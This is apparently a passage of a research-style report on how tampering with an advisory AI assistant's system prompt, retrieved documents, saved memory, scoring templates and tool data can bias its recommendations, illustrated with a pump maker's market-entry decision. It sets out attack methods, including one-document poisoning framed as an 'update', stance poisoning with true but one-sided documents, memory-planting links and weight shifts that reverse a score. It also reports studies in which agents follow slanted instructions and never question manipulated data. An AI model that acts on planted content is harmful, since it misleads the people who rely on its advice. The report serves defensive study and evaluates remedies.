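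The measured rate also depends on which model judges the replies. The judge read each reply and decided which flight it recommended, and for the same 1,000 replies from the open-weight models, three judges gave sponsored rates of 47, 65 and 71 per cent. For GPT-4o, Wu and colleagues' figures imply a rate of about 71 per cent, while Maier and colleagues found 45 per cent. Maier and colleagues think the most likely reason is that OpenAI had changed the model without changing its name. If so, a company will have to measure its assistant's resistance again after each update.

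### What a request for a table can and cannot correct

Maier and colleagues also looked for something an ordinary user could do. They wrote four additions to the user's message, none longer than 30 tokens, and left the system prompt unchanged. The table shows the share of trials in which the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user added | Ten open-weight models (average) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o |
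|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 61% | 45% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 0% | 3% |
| Choose the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 0% | 13% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 27% | 6% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then choose the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |

Requesting a table worked best, cutting GPT-4o's rate from 45 per cent to zero. With 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, but the drop is far too large to be chance. The operator's authority evidently does not make a suggestion in the system prompt binding.

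The request to disregard the sponsorship worked nearly as well on most models. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which still recommended the sponsored flight in 13 per cent of trials. Maier and colleagues attribute this to how closely the model follows the ranking of instructions. One model is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the concern that training models more strictly to resist user overrides would also protect an intruder's edit. A firm order in the system prompt might be harder to override than the suggestion used in these tests.

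Correcting the problem from the operator's side was less effective. When Maier and colleagues used a system instruction to tell GPT-4o to serve only the customer's interests, it still recommended the sponsored flight in 26 per cent of trials. An operator who suspects tampering would be unwise to leave the altered text in place and rely on a new instruction to be fair.

The successful request included both a table and an instruction to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. That instruction alone lowered the open-weight average to 2.4 per cent, and Maier and colleagues did not test a table without it, so it may account for most of the request's effect. Price can settle a choice of flights between two airports, but a strategy team has no equally simple rule, because the cheaper country to enter may be the wrong one.

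The flight experiment also left the evidence intact. The user's message listed the flights with their correct prices, so the model had full details of both options regardless of the system prompt. An advisory assistant, however, usually finds the evidence itself. If someone has altered a tariff figure in the knowledge base, a neutral table will repeat the wrong figure. An altered prompt could also lead the assistant to leave an option out of the table.

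A changed instruction can even bias a table in which every entry is true. Suppose a full comparison of the two countries has five rows, with country A ahead on market size and transport and country B ahead on tariffs, political risk and local competition. An intruder alters the pump maker's system prompt so that comparisons have only three rows and always include market size and transport. If the third row is tariffs, the table shows A ahead by two rows to one. An analyst who checks all three rows against the source reports will find no mistake.

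The remedy probably carries over only to the extent that the user does the work the configuration would otherwise do. If the strategy team names both countries, lists its five criteria and supplies figures from a source outside the assistant, the altered instruction has less to influence. The team then has the travellers' advantage of starting with a complete list. But it has also done much of the analysis the company bought the assistant to do, and neither study tested this on a question with no agreed answer.

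### The changed prompt at xAI, and quieter changes

The best-known public case of an unauthorised prompt change was easy to notice. In 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, repeatedly brought up a debunked theory of "white genocide" in South Africa. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator*, it did so in replies to unrelated questions. xAI later blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt.

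The change was easy to notice because Grok brought up South African politics in answers to unrelated questions, and users could tell that was wrong without knowing anything about the subject. Grok also answers in public on X, so thousands of people could see the replies and compare them. The pump manufacturer's assistant answers one analyst at a time, and two analysts who get slanted answers to different questions may never compare them.

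xAI's measures after Grok's failures included publishing its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, adding review steps and setting up round-the-clock monitoring. Publication lets outsiders read the approved text, but it doesn't prove that the live service uses that text at a given moment. A consultancy would also hesitate to follow the example. Bain's prompt for Pyxis, as CodeWall describes it, contained the firm's own methods, which Bain would hardly want competitors to read.

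Grok can give strange answers even when no one has changed its prompt. In August 2026, users wrote false and violent statements about Musk in their X profiles, then asked Grok to repeat what the profiles said, which it did. IBTimes UK describes this as indirect prompt injection. Grok's instructions could have been exactly as xAI had approved them, in which case a review of the prompt would have found nothing. In its replies, Grok attributed the incident to a "prompt-injection glitch", but a chatbot can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour without access to the cause. IBTimes UK found no formal statement from xAI.

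An attacker who wanted to influence a company's strategy would avoid anything so visible. If the pump maker's assistant praised country A in an answer about payroll software, someone would report it the same day. An instruction to treat unsettled regulation as a more serious risk than high tariffs would affect only questions where both come up, and it would look like a view the methods group might hold. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* describes a commercial version, in which the system favours the category where a product is prominent without naming the product, so a filter or reader has no product mention to flag.

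General tests of quality may not reveal the change either. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that prompting models to serve advertisements while answering users lowered their scores by only about 2 per cent on certain benchmarks. Weighing one risk a little more heavily is a smaller departure from normal work than inserting advertisements, so an instruction to do so might not lower the scores at all.

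## Altering the documents the assistant retrieves

An attacker who cannot reach an advisory assistant's instructions may still be able to bias its advice through the documents it searches. Xu and colleagues' survey includes 64 papers on attacking such systems, and they class 42 of these as covering attacks that put harmful material into the knowledge base, or a similar store, before anyone asks a question.

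### Being found and being believed

A planted document changes an answer only if the search selects it and the model then adopts its content. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Let *t* be the planted text, *q* the question and *a* the answer the attacker wants. If *D* is the collection, *R* the retrieval step, *F* the model and *P* its instructions, the conditions are

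$$t \in R(q, D \cup \{t\})$$

$$F(q, \{t\}, P) = a$$

The second condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer after reading only *t*. A model that does so is more likely to give that answer when it reads *t* among other passages, although genuine passages can still outweigh *t*.

The search can select a planted text that doesn't change the model's answer, or miss one that would. When Zou and colleagues planted texts that only repeated the question, the search selected them every time, but the model gave the attacker's answer to just 3 per cent of the questions because the texts contained no claim for it to repeat. False statements written without regard to the search succeeded for 69 per cent of the same questions, although the search missed about half of these statements. Texts written both to be selected and to change the answer succeeded for 97 per cent.

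### Editing, deleting and re-ranking

Someone with write access to the whole knowledge base can also edit documents that the assistant already retrieves. Suppose the pump manufacturer's assistant retrieves a report on country B whenever the strategy team asks about entering a market, and an attacker changes the tariff in that report from 4 to 14 per cent. The report still meets the retrieval condition, because one altered figure hardly moves the passage's vector and the report keeps its rank. Its author and its place in the folder also stay the same, so an analyst who follows the citation will find a familiar document that contains the wrong number.

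Deleting a report can bias the assistant's advice even if all the remaining text is true. In the earlier example, the assistant retrieved five passages, three favouring country B and two favouring country A. If someone deletes one of the three favouring B, the sixth-ranked passage takes its place. If that passage favours A, the model now receives three passages for A and two for B. Restricting access to the report could have the same effect for staff who can no longer open it.

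The attacker could also change the order of the documents without editing them, for instance by altering the labels or settings that the ranking depends on. Xu and colleagues describe attacks on the embedding model that make a chosen phrase in a question bring up the attacker's material. Only 5 of the 64 attack papers centre on manipulating retrieval in these ways. The best-known experiments only add documents, so they do not measure what an attacker could achieve by editing or deleting existing ones, which would probably require fewer changes.

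### False documents, from five per question to one

In February 2024, Zou and colleagues posted the first version of a paper describing an attack that researchers still use as a benchmark. The team took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three public datasets and chose a wrong answer to each question. They added five short false texts per question to collections of between 2.7 and 8.8 million texts. The attacker could not read the collection or query the assistant, and in the harder version of the test also knew nothing about the search software.

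Zou and colleagues summarise the attack's success rate as 90 per cent, and it reached 97 per cent on Natural Questions, one of their three datasets. Across all three datasets and eight models, the harder version of the attack succeeded on 88 to 99 per cent of questions. They suggest that an attacker could use the method to make an assistant recommend a particular brand or report that a healthy company faces bankruptcy. They name an insider as one route into a company's private knowledge base.

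The attack's success depends heavily on the number of planted texts. The assistant read five passages per question, and on Natural Questions about 96 per cent of them were planted. Reading more passages made the attack less successful, but it still worked for 41 per cent of questions when the assistant read 50 passages, at most five of them planted.

The attacker did not need to know the exact wording of the question. When a model reworded the questions, the attack still succeeded for 79 to 93 per cent of them. A strategy team may vary its request more than the model did, for example by asking about growth in one session and risk in the next.

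In 2026, researchers concentrated on attackers who can add only one document per question. In tests reported in *ToxicRAG*, the original attack succeeded for 22 to 46 per cent of questions under that limit, while the paper's new attack succeeded for 61 to 91 per cent. The new attack presents the falsehood as an update. Its document acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that made it obsolete, and attributes the new answer to several authorities. *One Shot Dominance* (2025), an older one-document attack designed for questions that require several linked facts, succeeded for 53 to 83 per cent in the same tests.

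The update form would suit a business setting, where figures do change. A note that country B raised its tariffs in March, with citations to a ministry and a trade association, would look like many other notes in the pump maker's files. It would also give the model a reason to disregard older reports that contradict it.

These tests favoured the attacker. For Natural Questions, the assistant searched only 115 to 127 genuine passages, and the four models were small, with 4 to 8 billion weights. Each figure comes from a single run. On the dataset with the largest collection, 9,139 genuine passages, a planted document appeared among the five retrieved for 66 per cent of questions, and the attack succeeded for 61 to 63 per cent. There, the attack apparently failed more often because the search missed the planted documents than because the model disregarded them.

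*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tested one altered document per question against much larger collections. The attack takes a genuine passage on the subject, rewords it to stay close to the question, and adds a sentence stating the false claim in the same style. It succeeded for 57.5 per cent of questions with a collection of 361,000 passages, and for 54.8 per cent on another dataset with 8.8 million. In a separate series of tests on the first dataset, the success rate fell from 59.8 per cent with 100,000 passages to 41.5 per cent with 21 million.

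Qian also asked ten people with research experience to rate documents without knowing which were planted. They flagged 22 of the 150 planted documents as suspicious and 11 of 150 genuine ones. The difference could be due to chance. The raters had no reason to check the claims against other sources, but staff who approve uploads may not check them either.

| Test | Planted texts per question | Genuine passages searched | Models | Success |
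|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 | 2.7 to 8.8 million | Eight, including GPT-4 | 88–99% |
| *ToxicRAG* | 1 | 115 to 9,139 | Four small models | 61–91% |
| Qian | 1 | 361,000 and 8.8 million | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 57.5% and 54.8% |

The success rates are not directly comparable. Zou and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the reply, while Qian had a second model judge whether the reply endorsed it. On Natural Questions, Qian's attack scores 68.9 per cent by the first method and 57.5 per cent by the second.

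Qian's attacker also needs to know the inner workings of the embedding model. When Qian tuned the documents on one embedding model and tried them on five other retrieval systems, the average success rate was 39.3 per cent. Ranking the results a second time lowered the original rate from 57.5 to 46.8 per cent, and having the model answer from each passage separately and then taking a majority vote lowered it to 38.2 per cent. Voting works for short answers such as a name or a date, but five essays on whether to enter country A have no obvious majority.

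All the questions in these tests had a known answer, which the models had sometimes learned in training. Qian found that about 18 per cent of the failed attacks involved well-established facts, such as the speed of light, where the model kept to what it already knew. The pump maker would get little such protection, because no model learned last quarter's sales in country B in training, and the assistant has only the company's documents to go on.

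### Stance poisoning with true documents

An attacker may be able to bias the assistant's advice by adding accurate documents that argue only one side, a method called stance poisoning. For the pump maker, these could be seven well-sourced notes on country A's growth, ports and low taxes, none of which mentions its courts. A reviewer who checked each note for errors would find nothing to remove.

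*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such documents shift an assistant's answers. The test used 210 questions, five on each of 42 controversial public issues, including whether pharmacies should sell birth control without a prescription and whether electronic voting machines are the best way to vote. The assistant searched a collection of about 52,000 documents that contained genuine arguments on both sides. The main model was Claude Opus 4.8.

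A language model wrote the planted documents, each 45 to 82 words long, from published arguments. In one version of the collection they all supported the proposal in question, and in another they all opposed it. Two people checked a sample of 252 of the 588 documents. After resolving their disagreements, they judged that the supplied sources supported every checkable claim and that every document in the sample took the intended side.

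A second model, GPT-5 mini, classified each answer as pro, neutral or con. The stance score *s* is the number of pro answers minus the number of con answers, divided by the number of valid answers:

$$s = \frac{n_{\text{pro}} - n_{\text{con}}}{n_{\text{valid}}}$$

Refusals and blocked answers do not count as valid. A score of +1 means every answer supports the proposal, −1 means every answer opposes it, and 0 means equal numbers support and oppose it. For example, 110 pro, 68 neutral and 32 con answers give (110 − 32) / 210, or about +0.37.

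Yang and colleagues planted two, four, five or seven documents per issue. They measured the poisoning share against the documents on that issue from the same debate collection. With seven planted per issue, the share averaged 18.9 per cent across the 42 issues, equivalent to adding seven documents to an existing 30 (7/37). Those 294 planted documents made up only about half a per cent of everything the assistant could search.

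| Planted documents per issue | Average share | Score when they support the proposal | Score when they oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.043 | +0.043 |
| 2 | 6.4% | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 4 | 11.9% | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 5 | 14.4% | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 7 | 18.9% | +0.373 | −0.325 |

The score moved further with each increase, in both directions. With 209 or 210 valid answers, the highest score corresponds to 78 more pro answers than con answers, compared with nine more when nothing had been planted. The number of answers that changed can't be determined from the score. It would be about 69, a third of the total, if every affected answer moved one step, from con to neutral or from neutral to pro, and about 35 if every one moved from con to pro.

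Yang and colleagues compare the poisoned scores with zero, but it would be fairer to compare them with the unpoisoned score of +0.043, which they report only for Claude Opus 4.8 and in a separate test of answer quality. The choice of baseline makes little difference at the higher levels of poisoning. For two supporting documents, however, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from +0.014 to +0.215, which includes +0.043. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that two supporting documents changed the answers, though the shift from two opposing documents is clearer.

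The planted documents had more influence than their share of the issue's documents would suggest, partly because the search favoured them. Each was short and made a single argument, which may have brought its vector closer to the question's. At the highest level, the model read an average of 1.74 planted passages out of five (35 per cent) when they supported the proposal and 1.42 when they opposed it. In the supporting case, if the remaining passages were evenly divided, the model would have read about twice as much for the proposal as against it.

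### Results on other models

Yang and colleagues repeated the test at the highest level with four models from other suppliers. They do not report unpoisoned scores for these models, so a single score could partly reflect a model's own leaning. Subtracting the score with opposing documents from the score with supporting documents largely removes this problem, because a constant leaning would affect both scores.

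| Model | Planted documents support | Planted documents oppose | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Maverick-17B | +0.495 | −0.314 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.370 | −0.424 | 0.79 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +0.435 | −0.353 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.373 | −0.325 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.318 | −0.095 | 0.41 |

Four of the five models reacted about equally, and the fifth, Gemma, reacted about half as much. Gemma also refused or had its answers blocked more often, which removed up to 18 of its 210 answers from the score. The models differed far more in the flight tests. Choosing a different supplier may therefore protect less against slanted documents than against a slanted instruction, since a model that follows its evidence faithfully will also follow the slant in it. Five models are too few to be sure of this.

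### From public controversies to business strategy

Questions such as whether standardised tests are a good idea have no agreed answer, and neither does the choice between two countries. The model's training data will have included years of public argument about standardised tests but probably nothing about the pump maker's distributors in country A, which could make the business question easier to bias. On the other hand, a market study contains prices and volumes that limit which conclusions are reasonable, while many public controversies depend on values.

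An attacker would need to add very few documents on a narrow subject, such as a small acquisition target, because few exist already. Yang and colleagues had to plant seven documents to make up 18.9 per cent of those on an issue that already had 30. If the pump maker has only eight documents on country A, two more would make up 20 per cent. However, employees who work on a narrow subject might know every document about it and notice the additions.

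The experiment's instructions probably strengthened the effect. They told the model to answer in three to five sentences, use only the retrieved documents, and not describe those documents as insufficient. A company could instead instruct its assistant to point out when most of its sources favour one side. A longer report would also have room for the opposing case. Yang and colleagues did not test either change.

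The scores depend on GPT-5 mini's classification of each answer. In a check of 50 answers, its classification matched the reference label 45 times. A model proposed the reference labels and a human reviewed them. All 50 answers came from unpoisoned tests, so the error rate on slanted answers could differ. The paper is a preprint from October 2026 and covers one search system and one language. The direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact figures, because the same pattern appeared in both directions and in every model.

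### Giving each side a fixed number of passages

Yang and colleagues also tested a remedy that does not require anyone to identify the planted documents. A small model running on the company's own computer labels each of the top 20 search results as supporting, opposing or neutral. The software then gives the assistant the two highest-ranked supporting passages, the two highest-ranked opposing ones and one neutral one. If a category has too few passages, the software looks as far down the list as rank 50. The full method also adds an instruction warning the assistant that its sources may be unbalanced and asking it to weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

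The table gives the scores for Claude Opus 4.8 with seven planted documents per issue.

| Method | Planted documents support | Planted documents oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | +0.373 | −0.325 |
| Warning only | +0.256 | −0.291 |
| Fixed numbers only | +0.153 | +0.038 |
| Fixed numbers and warning | +0.024 | +0.019 |

The warning alone did little, much as an instruction to serve only the customer had only partly corrected GPT-4o's flight recommendations. A warning cannot supply an argument that the search left out. The full method brought the score closer to zero by 0.106 to 0.350 across all four levels of poisoning, though the evidence was weak at the lowest level. It also worked on the other four models, whose scores remained between +0.045 and +0.063 when the planted documents supported the proposal. Part of what remains may be the models' ordinary leaning, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored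 +0.043 with no planted documents.

Choosing passages for variety was less reliable. Yang and colleagues tried a standard method that avoids passages similar to those already chosen, but five passages can use different words and arguments and still favour the same side. With opposing documents in the collection, the method let through slightly fewer planted passages per question than the fixed numbers did (0.90 compared with 0.99), but its score was −0.148, compared with +0.038 for the fixed numbers alone.

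The remedy adds little time. Labelling 20 passages took about 0.09 seconds on a graphics processor, or 1.5 per cent of the time needed to write an answer. It also did not appear to harm answers when nobody had planted anything. A model that graded the answers without knowing which method had produced them gave them 4.5 out of 5 for covering the arguments with the full method and 4.0 without it, and accuracy scores hardly changed.

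The labels can be wrong, though. In one case, two planted documents supported electronic voting machines by attacking online voting. Because of their hostile tone, the small model labelled both as opposed to the machines and put them in the places reserved for that side. The main model therefore received four passages in favour and none against. Business documents often support one option by criticising another, and a note that promotes country A by listing the dangers of country B could be mislabelled for the same reason.

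A more basic objection is that balance can mislead. Suppose 18 of the pump maker's 20 relevant reports advise against entering country A because its courts do not enforce contracts, and two old reports are in favour. An ordinary search would probably give the model four or five passages against. The fixed numbers would give it two on each side, and the warning would make it more likely to treat the question as open. The assistant would then present a poor option as a close decision, although nobody had tampered with anything.

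An attacker could exploit the same rule. Two planted documents favouring country A, ranked above the two old reports, would take both supporting places and make up 40 per cent of what the model reads, however many reports disagree. Even in the experiment, about one planted passage per question got through under the fixed numbers.

Yang and colleagues intend the method for questions that have evidence for several positions and no widely accepted answer. Someone must therefore decide which questions qualify before the software balances anything. That decision is fairly easy for a public controversy, but with a proposed acquisition, the strategy team often wants the assistant to find out whether the evidence is evenly divided.

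## Altering memory, scoring frameworks and reference data

An advisory assistant also reads saved notes and scoring templates but rarely cites them. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that companies were using website buttons to try to add lasting preferences to the notes saved by visitors' AI assistants, apparently for marketing.

### Links that plant preferences

Most major assistants accept links that open the assistant with a request already filled in. A website can use such a link for something harmless, such as summarising an article. In the cases Microsoft found, the request also included an instruction to remember the company behind the website, usually as a trusted source on its subject. A visitor who clicked might see only a useful summary, but if the assistant followed the instruction, it also saved the claim to its memory, so a single click combined prompt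 injection with memory tampering.

Suppose a purchasing manager at the pump manufacturer clicks one of these buttons on a valve supplier's blog. Weeks later she asks for a shortlist of valve suppliers, and the assistant's notes describe that supplier as an authority on valves. She could find the note in the assistant's settings, but she has no reason to connect the shortlist with a blog post she has forgotten.

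Microsoft reviewed AI-related links in 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools that promise to raise a website's visibility in AI answers, so a marketing department needs little technical skill to copy it.

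The most aggressive prompts put product features and selling points into the assistant's memory. Most of the prompts Microsoft quotes only asked the assistant to treat a source as trusted, but that could affect more answers than a slogan. An assistant that trusts the valve supplier's blog might rely on its test results even when the manager asks about a competitor's valves. Microsoft also warns that the assistant might extend its trust to comments and forum posts on the same site, which anyone can write.

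The 50 prompts are attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved a note or how many recommendations changed. It says that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported behaviours. Its story of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud supplier after clicking a button is hypothetical. However, the count probably omits many prompts, because it covers only links found in email traffic, and most visitors would see the button on the website itself.

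### From a saved note to a changed answer

Laboratory tests give some idea of the effects that Microsoft did not measure. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, put the hidden instructions in documents instead of links. A planted note changes a later answer only if the assistant saves it, retrieves it in another session and then acts on it, so the chance of success is

$$p = p_{\text{save}} \times p_{\text{retrieve}} \times p_{\text{use}}$$

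Each rate covers only the cases that passed the previous step. If an assistant saved 90 per cent of planted notes, retrieved 70 per cent of those when they mattered and acted on 60 per cent of the ones it retrieved, the attack would succeed about 38 per cent of the time.

The models differed most in how often they saved planted notes. GPT-5.5 saved them in up to 99.8 per cent of tests and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 notes that aimed to change an agent's actions. Once an assistant had retrieved such a note, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 per cent of tests, depending on the model. For assistants whose notes are managed by a separate program, Pulipaka and colleagues put the success rate of the attack from start to finish at 41 to 74 per cent in conversational tests.

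Those rates are for a skilled attacker. Pulipaka and colleagues used language models to refine the hidden instructions repeatedly, and reworded the notes so that likely questions would retrieve them. The marketing prompts that Microsoft quotes were plain requests, which assistants may save less often.

The risk also depends on which program manages the assistant's notes. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that planted material spread through all five memory systems it tested, but to very different extents. Mem0 stored the material in only about 61 per cent of attempts, possibly because it uses a model to condense each session into a few facts and loses some details. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to save and retrieve notes more readily were easier to exploit, so an operator who wants an assistant to remember more takes on more of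 this risk.

A note can bias an analysis without naming any company. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* tested notes about a user's character, such as thrift or appetite for risk, in 105 professional scenarios where they should have made no difference. The notes changed the settings assistants chose for software tools. Across seven frontier models, they raised deviation scores by up to 3.6 points on a five-point scale, as scored by a model. At the pump maker, a note that the finance director dislikes risk might lead the assistant to choose a higher discount rate for a forecast, which would make profits in later years look smaller. The director might not see the rate when reading the forecast.

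### What framework data contains

The pump maker's market-entry template supplies many such settings at once.

| Part of the template | Example | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Market size, margin, regulation and ease of entry | Dropping regulation would remove the main advantage of a well-regulated country |
| Weights | Market size counts for 40 per cent | A higher weight would favour the larger market |
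| Thresholds | Reject a country if the investment takes over five years to pay back | A four-year limit could exclude a country before anyone scores it |
| Benchmarks | A sales network in a new market typically costs $12 million | A lower figure would make an ordinary cost look high |
| Definitions | "Market size" means all pump sales in the country | A narrower definition would shrink markets that favour domestic suppliers |
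| Sample analyses | Last year's assessment of another country | An altered example could teach the assistant to ignore currency risk, much as misleading examples in a system prompt would |

CodeWall reported gaining write access to BCG's pay and acquisition data and finding Bain's analytical frameworks in a chatbot's prompt, which suggests that outsiders can sometimes reach such material.

An assistant with an altered template can retrieve sound reports, score each country fairly and add up the scores correctly, and still recommend the country the attacker prefers. Even sound reasoning can't be relied on when its premises are unreliable, and the template provides some of those premises. A better model would not solve this problem, because it would apply the altered template at least as faithfully.

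Weights are especially hard to check because they record how much the company cares about one concern compared with others. An analyst can look up the correct tariff figure, but can only tell whether the weight on regulation should be 0.15 or 0.22 by checking what the company decided.

### How a small change in weights reverses a recommendation

Suppose the assistant has scored both countries out of ten. The figures are invented.

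| Criterion | Weight | Country A | Country B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market size | 0.40 | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| Margin | 0.25 | 6 | 7 | −1 |
| Regulation | 0.15 | 5 | 8 | −3 |
| Ease of entry | 0.20 | 7 | 6 | +1 |

The total for each country is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight:

$$S_A = 0.40(8) + 0.25(6) + 0.15(5) + 0.20(7) = 6.85$$

$$S_B = 0.40(6) + 0.25(7) + 0.15(8) + 0.20(6) = 6.55$$

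The assistant recommends country A, which leads by 0.30 points. Someone then moves 0.07 of weight from market size to regulation, so market size counts for 0.33 and regulation for 0.22. The weights still add up to 1, and no score has changed.

$$S_A = 0.33(8) + 0.25(6) + 0.22(5) + 0.20(7) = 6.64$$

$$S_B = 0.33(6) + 0.25(7) + 0.22(8) + 0.20(6) = 6.69$$

Country B now wins by 0.05. Market size is still the most important criterion, and the report could convincingly explain that country A's weak regulation outweighs its larger market.

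The last column of the table shows how much weight the attacker has to move. Each unit of weight taken from market size costs A two points of its lead, because A scores two points higher there. Each unit added to regulation costs A another three, because B scores three points higher there. If *x* is the weight moved, A's lead is

$$L(x) = 0.30 - (2 + 3)x = 0.30 - 5x$$

The lead reaches zero at *x* = 0.30 / 5 = 0.06, where both countries score 6.67. Any larger shift makes B the winner. For any two criteria, the tipping point is

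$$x^{*} = \frac{L}{d_{\text{from}} - d_{\text{to}}}$$

Here *L* is A's original lead and *d* is A's score minus B's on the criterion that loses or gains weight. The formula applies when the denominator is positive, meaning that the shift works against A, and when the criterion losing weight starts with at least the amount to be shifted.

Because the lead is the numerator, close decisions are the easiest to reverse. If the other two criteria had left A with a lead of only 0.10, shifting 0.02 of the weight would have produced a tie. With a lead of 1.00, the attacker would have to shift 0.20, half the weight on market size, and somebody in the methods group would probably question the change.

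The size of the shift needed to produce a tie depends on which criteria the attacker changes. Moving weight from market size to regulation requires the smallest shift, because A's biggest advantage is in market size and B's is in regulation. Moving weight from market size to margin would take a shift of 0.10, and moving it from ease of entry to margin would take 0.15. An attacker who can read the scores can calculate these shifts exactly. An outsider who edits the template before anyone has scored the countries must guess, but needs little inside knowledge to guess that A is the bigger market and B the better regulated one.

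This arithmetic assumes that the assistant applies the weights. It will if it passes the scores to a spreadsheet, but it may not if it weighs the criteria in prose. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that models giving investment advice based their decisions mainly on the customer's stated risk tolerance and were largely insensitive to the customer's other circumstances. An assistant that treated market entry the same way might ignore a shift of 0.07, but an attacker who knew which input dominated could target that input.

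### What a reader of the final report could notice

Altering a benchmark figure or a definition can change the same recommendation. Suppose the template gives a country one point for every $50 million of annual pump sales. If its reference table lists $400 million for country A and $300 million for country B, their market-size scores are 8 and 6.

If someone changes A's figure to $350 million, its score falls to 7 and its total to 6.45, just below B's 6.55. Alternatively, someone could redefine market size to count only sales open to foreign suppliers. If a quarter of A's market is reserved for domestic firms and none of B's is, A's figure falls to $300 million and its total to 6.05, even though every number in the report is true.

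| Alteration | What the report shows | What a reader would need to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on market size cut from 0.40 to 0.33 | The new weight, if the report prints the weights | The approved weights |
| Sales in A cut from $400 million to $350 million | An ordinary-looking figure | An independent source for the figure |
| Market size limited to sales open to foreign suppliers | The same label above different, true figures | The new definition and the old one |

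Altered weights are the easiest to notice if the report prints them, because there are only four and an experienced reader may remember them. If the report gives only the two totals, the reader cannot work out the weights.

An altered benchmark is harder to spot, since a report may contain dozens of figures and few readers know them by heart. A suspicious reader can still check a sales figure against a source outside the company. A date can also help, if somebody reads it. *AgentCheck* (2026) asked five AI agents for India's current population and gave them a census figure from 2011. Three presented it as current, while the other two noticed the year and gave the latest figure. An attacker could therefore restore an out-of-date benchmark instead of inventing a false one, and the change would look like a failure to update the data.

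Altered definitions are probably the hardest changes to notice, because the heading is still "market size", the figures match their sources, and both the original and the altered definition are reasonable. A pump maker that cannot sell to protected buyers might even prefer the narrower definition, but the change is still tampering because nobody at the company chose it.

Similar errors happen without an attacker. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports total revenue when the decision depends on revenue per customer. *FinVerify* (2026) attributed 32 of 190 failed runs by financial agents (16.8 per cent) to a wrong definition, method, formula or interpretation.

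### Experiments with altered figures and tables

The closest experiments altered the figures, labels or descriptions that AI agents received from their tools, rather than a strategy framework. This resembles tampering with benchmarks more than with a framework's weights.

Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing business advice in *AgentDrift*. They replayed ten users' 23-step financial conversations through seven models. At each step, the agent looked up data on ten shares, including a risk score from 1 to 5, and recommended a few of the shares. The researchers ran every conversation once with the original data and once with manipulated data, which included altered risk scores and slanted headlines.

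Shares too risky for the user appeared in 65 to 93 per cent of recommendations made with the manipulated data, compared with 46 to 78 per cent with the original data. The original rate was already high partly because the agent had only ten shares to choose from. In 1,563 steps with manipulated data, no agent openly questioned whether the data was reliable. Wu, Koshiyama and colleagues point out that this is expected, since developers build agents to rely on their tools. A standard measure of recommendation quality hardly changed, because it does not reflect whether a share is too risky for the user.

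The researchers also tried changing each risk score by no more than one step and leaving the headlines alone. This shifted Claude Sonnet 4.6's recommendations by 61 per cent as much as the full attack did, or about 0.23 on their scale compared with 0.384. The result is weak on its own, because repeating a conversation with the original data moved the recommendations of models run through online services by 0.17 to 0.23.

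An agent may keep using altered data even after recognising it. *Sell Me This Stock*, a later version of the study that included an eighth model, had the model check the data against what it had learned in training. On one frontier model, the check flagged the manipulation in 99 to 100 per cent of steps, but the recommendations were no more suitable than before.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) tested six models as agents to see whether they notice plausible errors in more general tasks. The agents treated a tool's error message as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials, and a plausible but wrong value as a problem in 58.8 per cent. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials where nothing was wrong, so some of the apparent detections were probably due to chance. Asking the agents to check each result made no difference. The wrong values were 20 to 60 per cent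 away from the true ones, whereas cutting a weight from 0.40 to 0.33 changes it by 17.5 per cent.

Removing data can also mislead an agent. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that when tools returned only part of the data, agents confidently made up an answer in up to 38 per cent of runs. An attacker who deleted a few rows from a benchmark table might therefore lead the assistant to invent the missing figures.

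Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, compared several ways of altering tool results in data analysis. Their software ran each tool normally, then changed the result before the agent saw it, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong shop. Across 118 tasks and three agent designs using a GPT model, the success rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points.

| What the software altered | Tasks the agents still got right |
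|---|---|
| Totals, averages and similar results | 50% |
| Names attached to figures | 59% |
| Descriptions of the data, replaced with outdated ones | 65% |
| Meanings of columns, swapped | 96% |

The agents coped best with swapped column meanings, although a reader of the final report would struggle to notice a changed definition. One likely reason is that the agents could inspect the original table, while a reader usually sees only the finished text. Tao and Yin warn against treating the figures as a ranking of causes, and their tables had only 3 to 12 rows.

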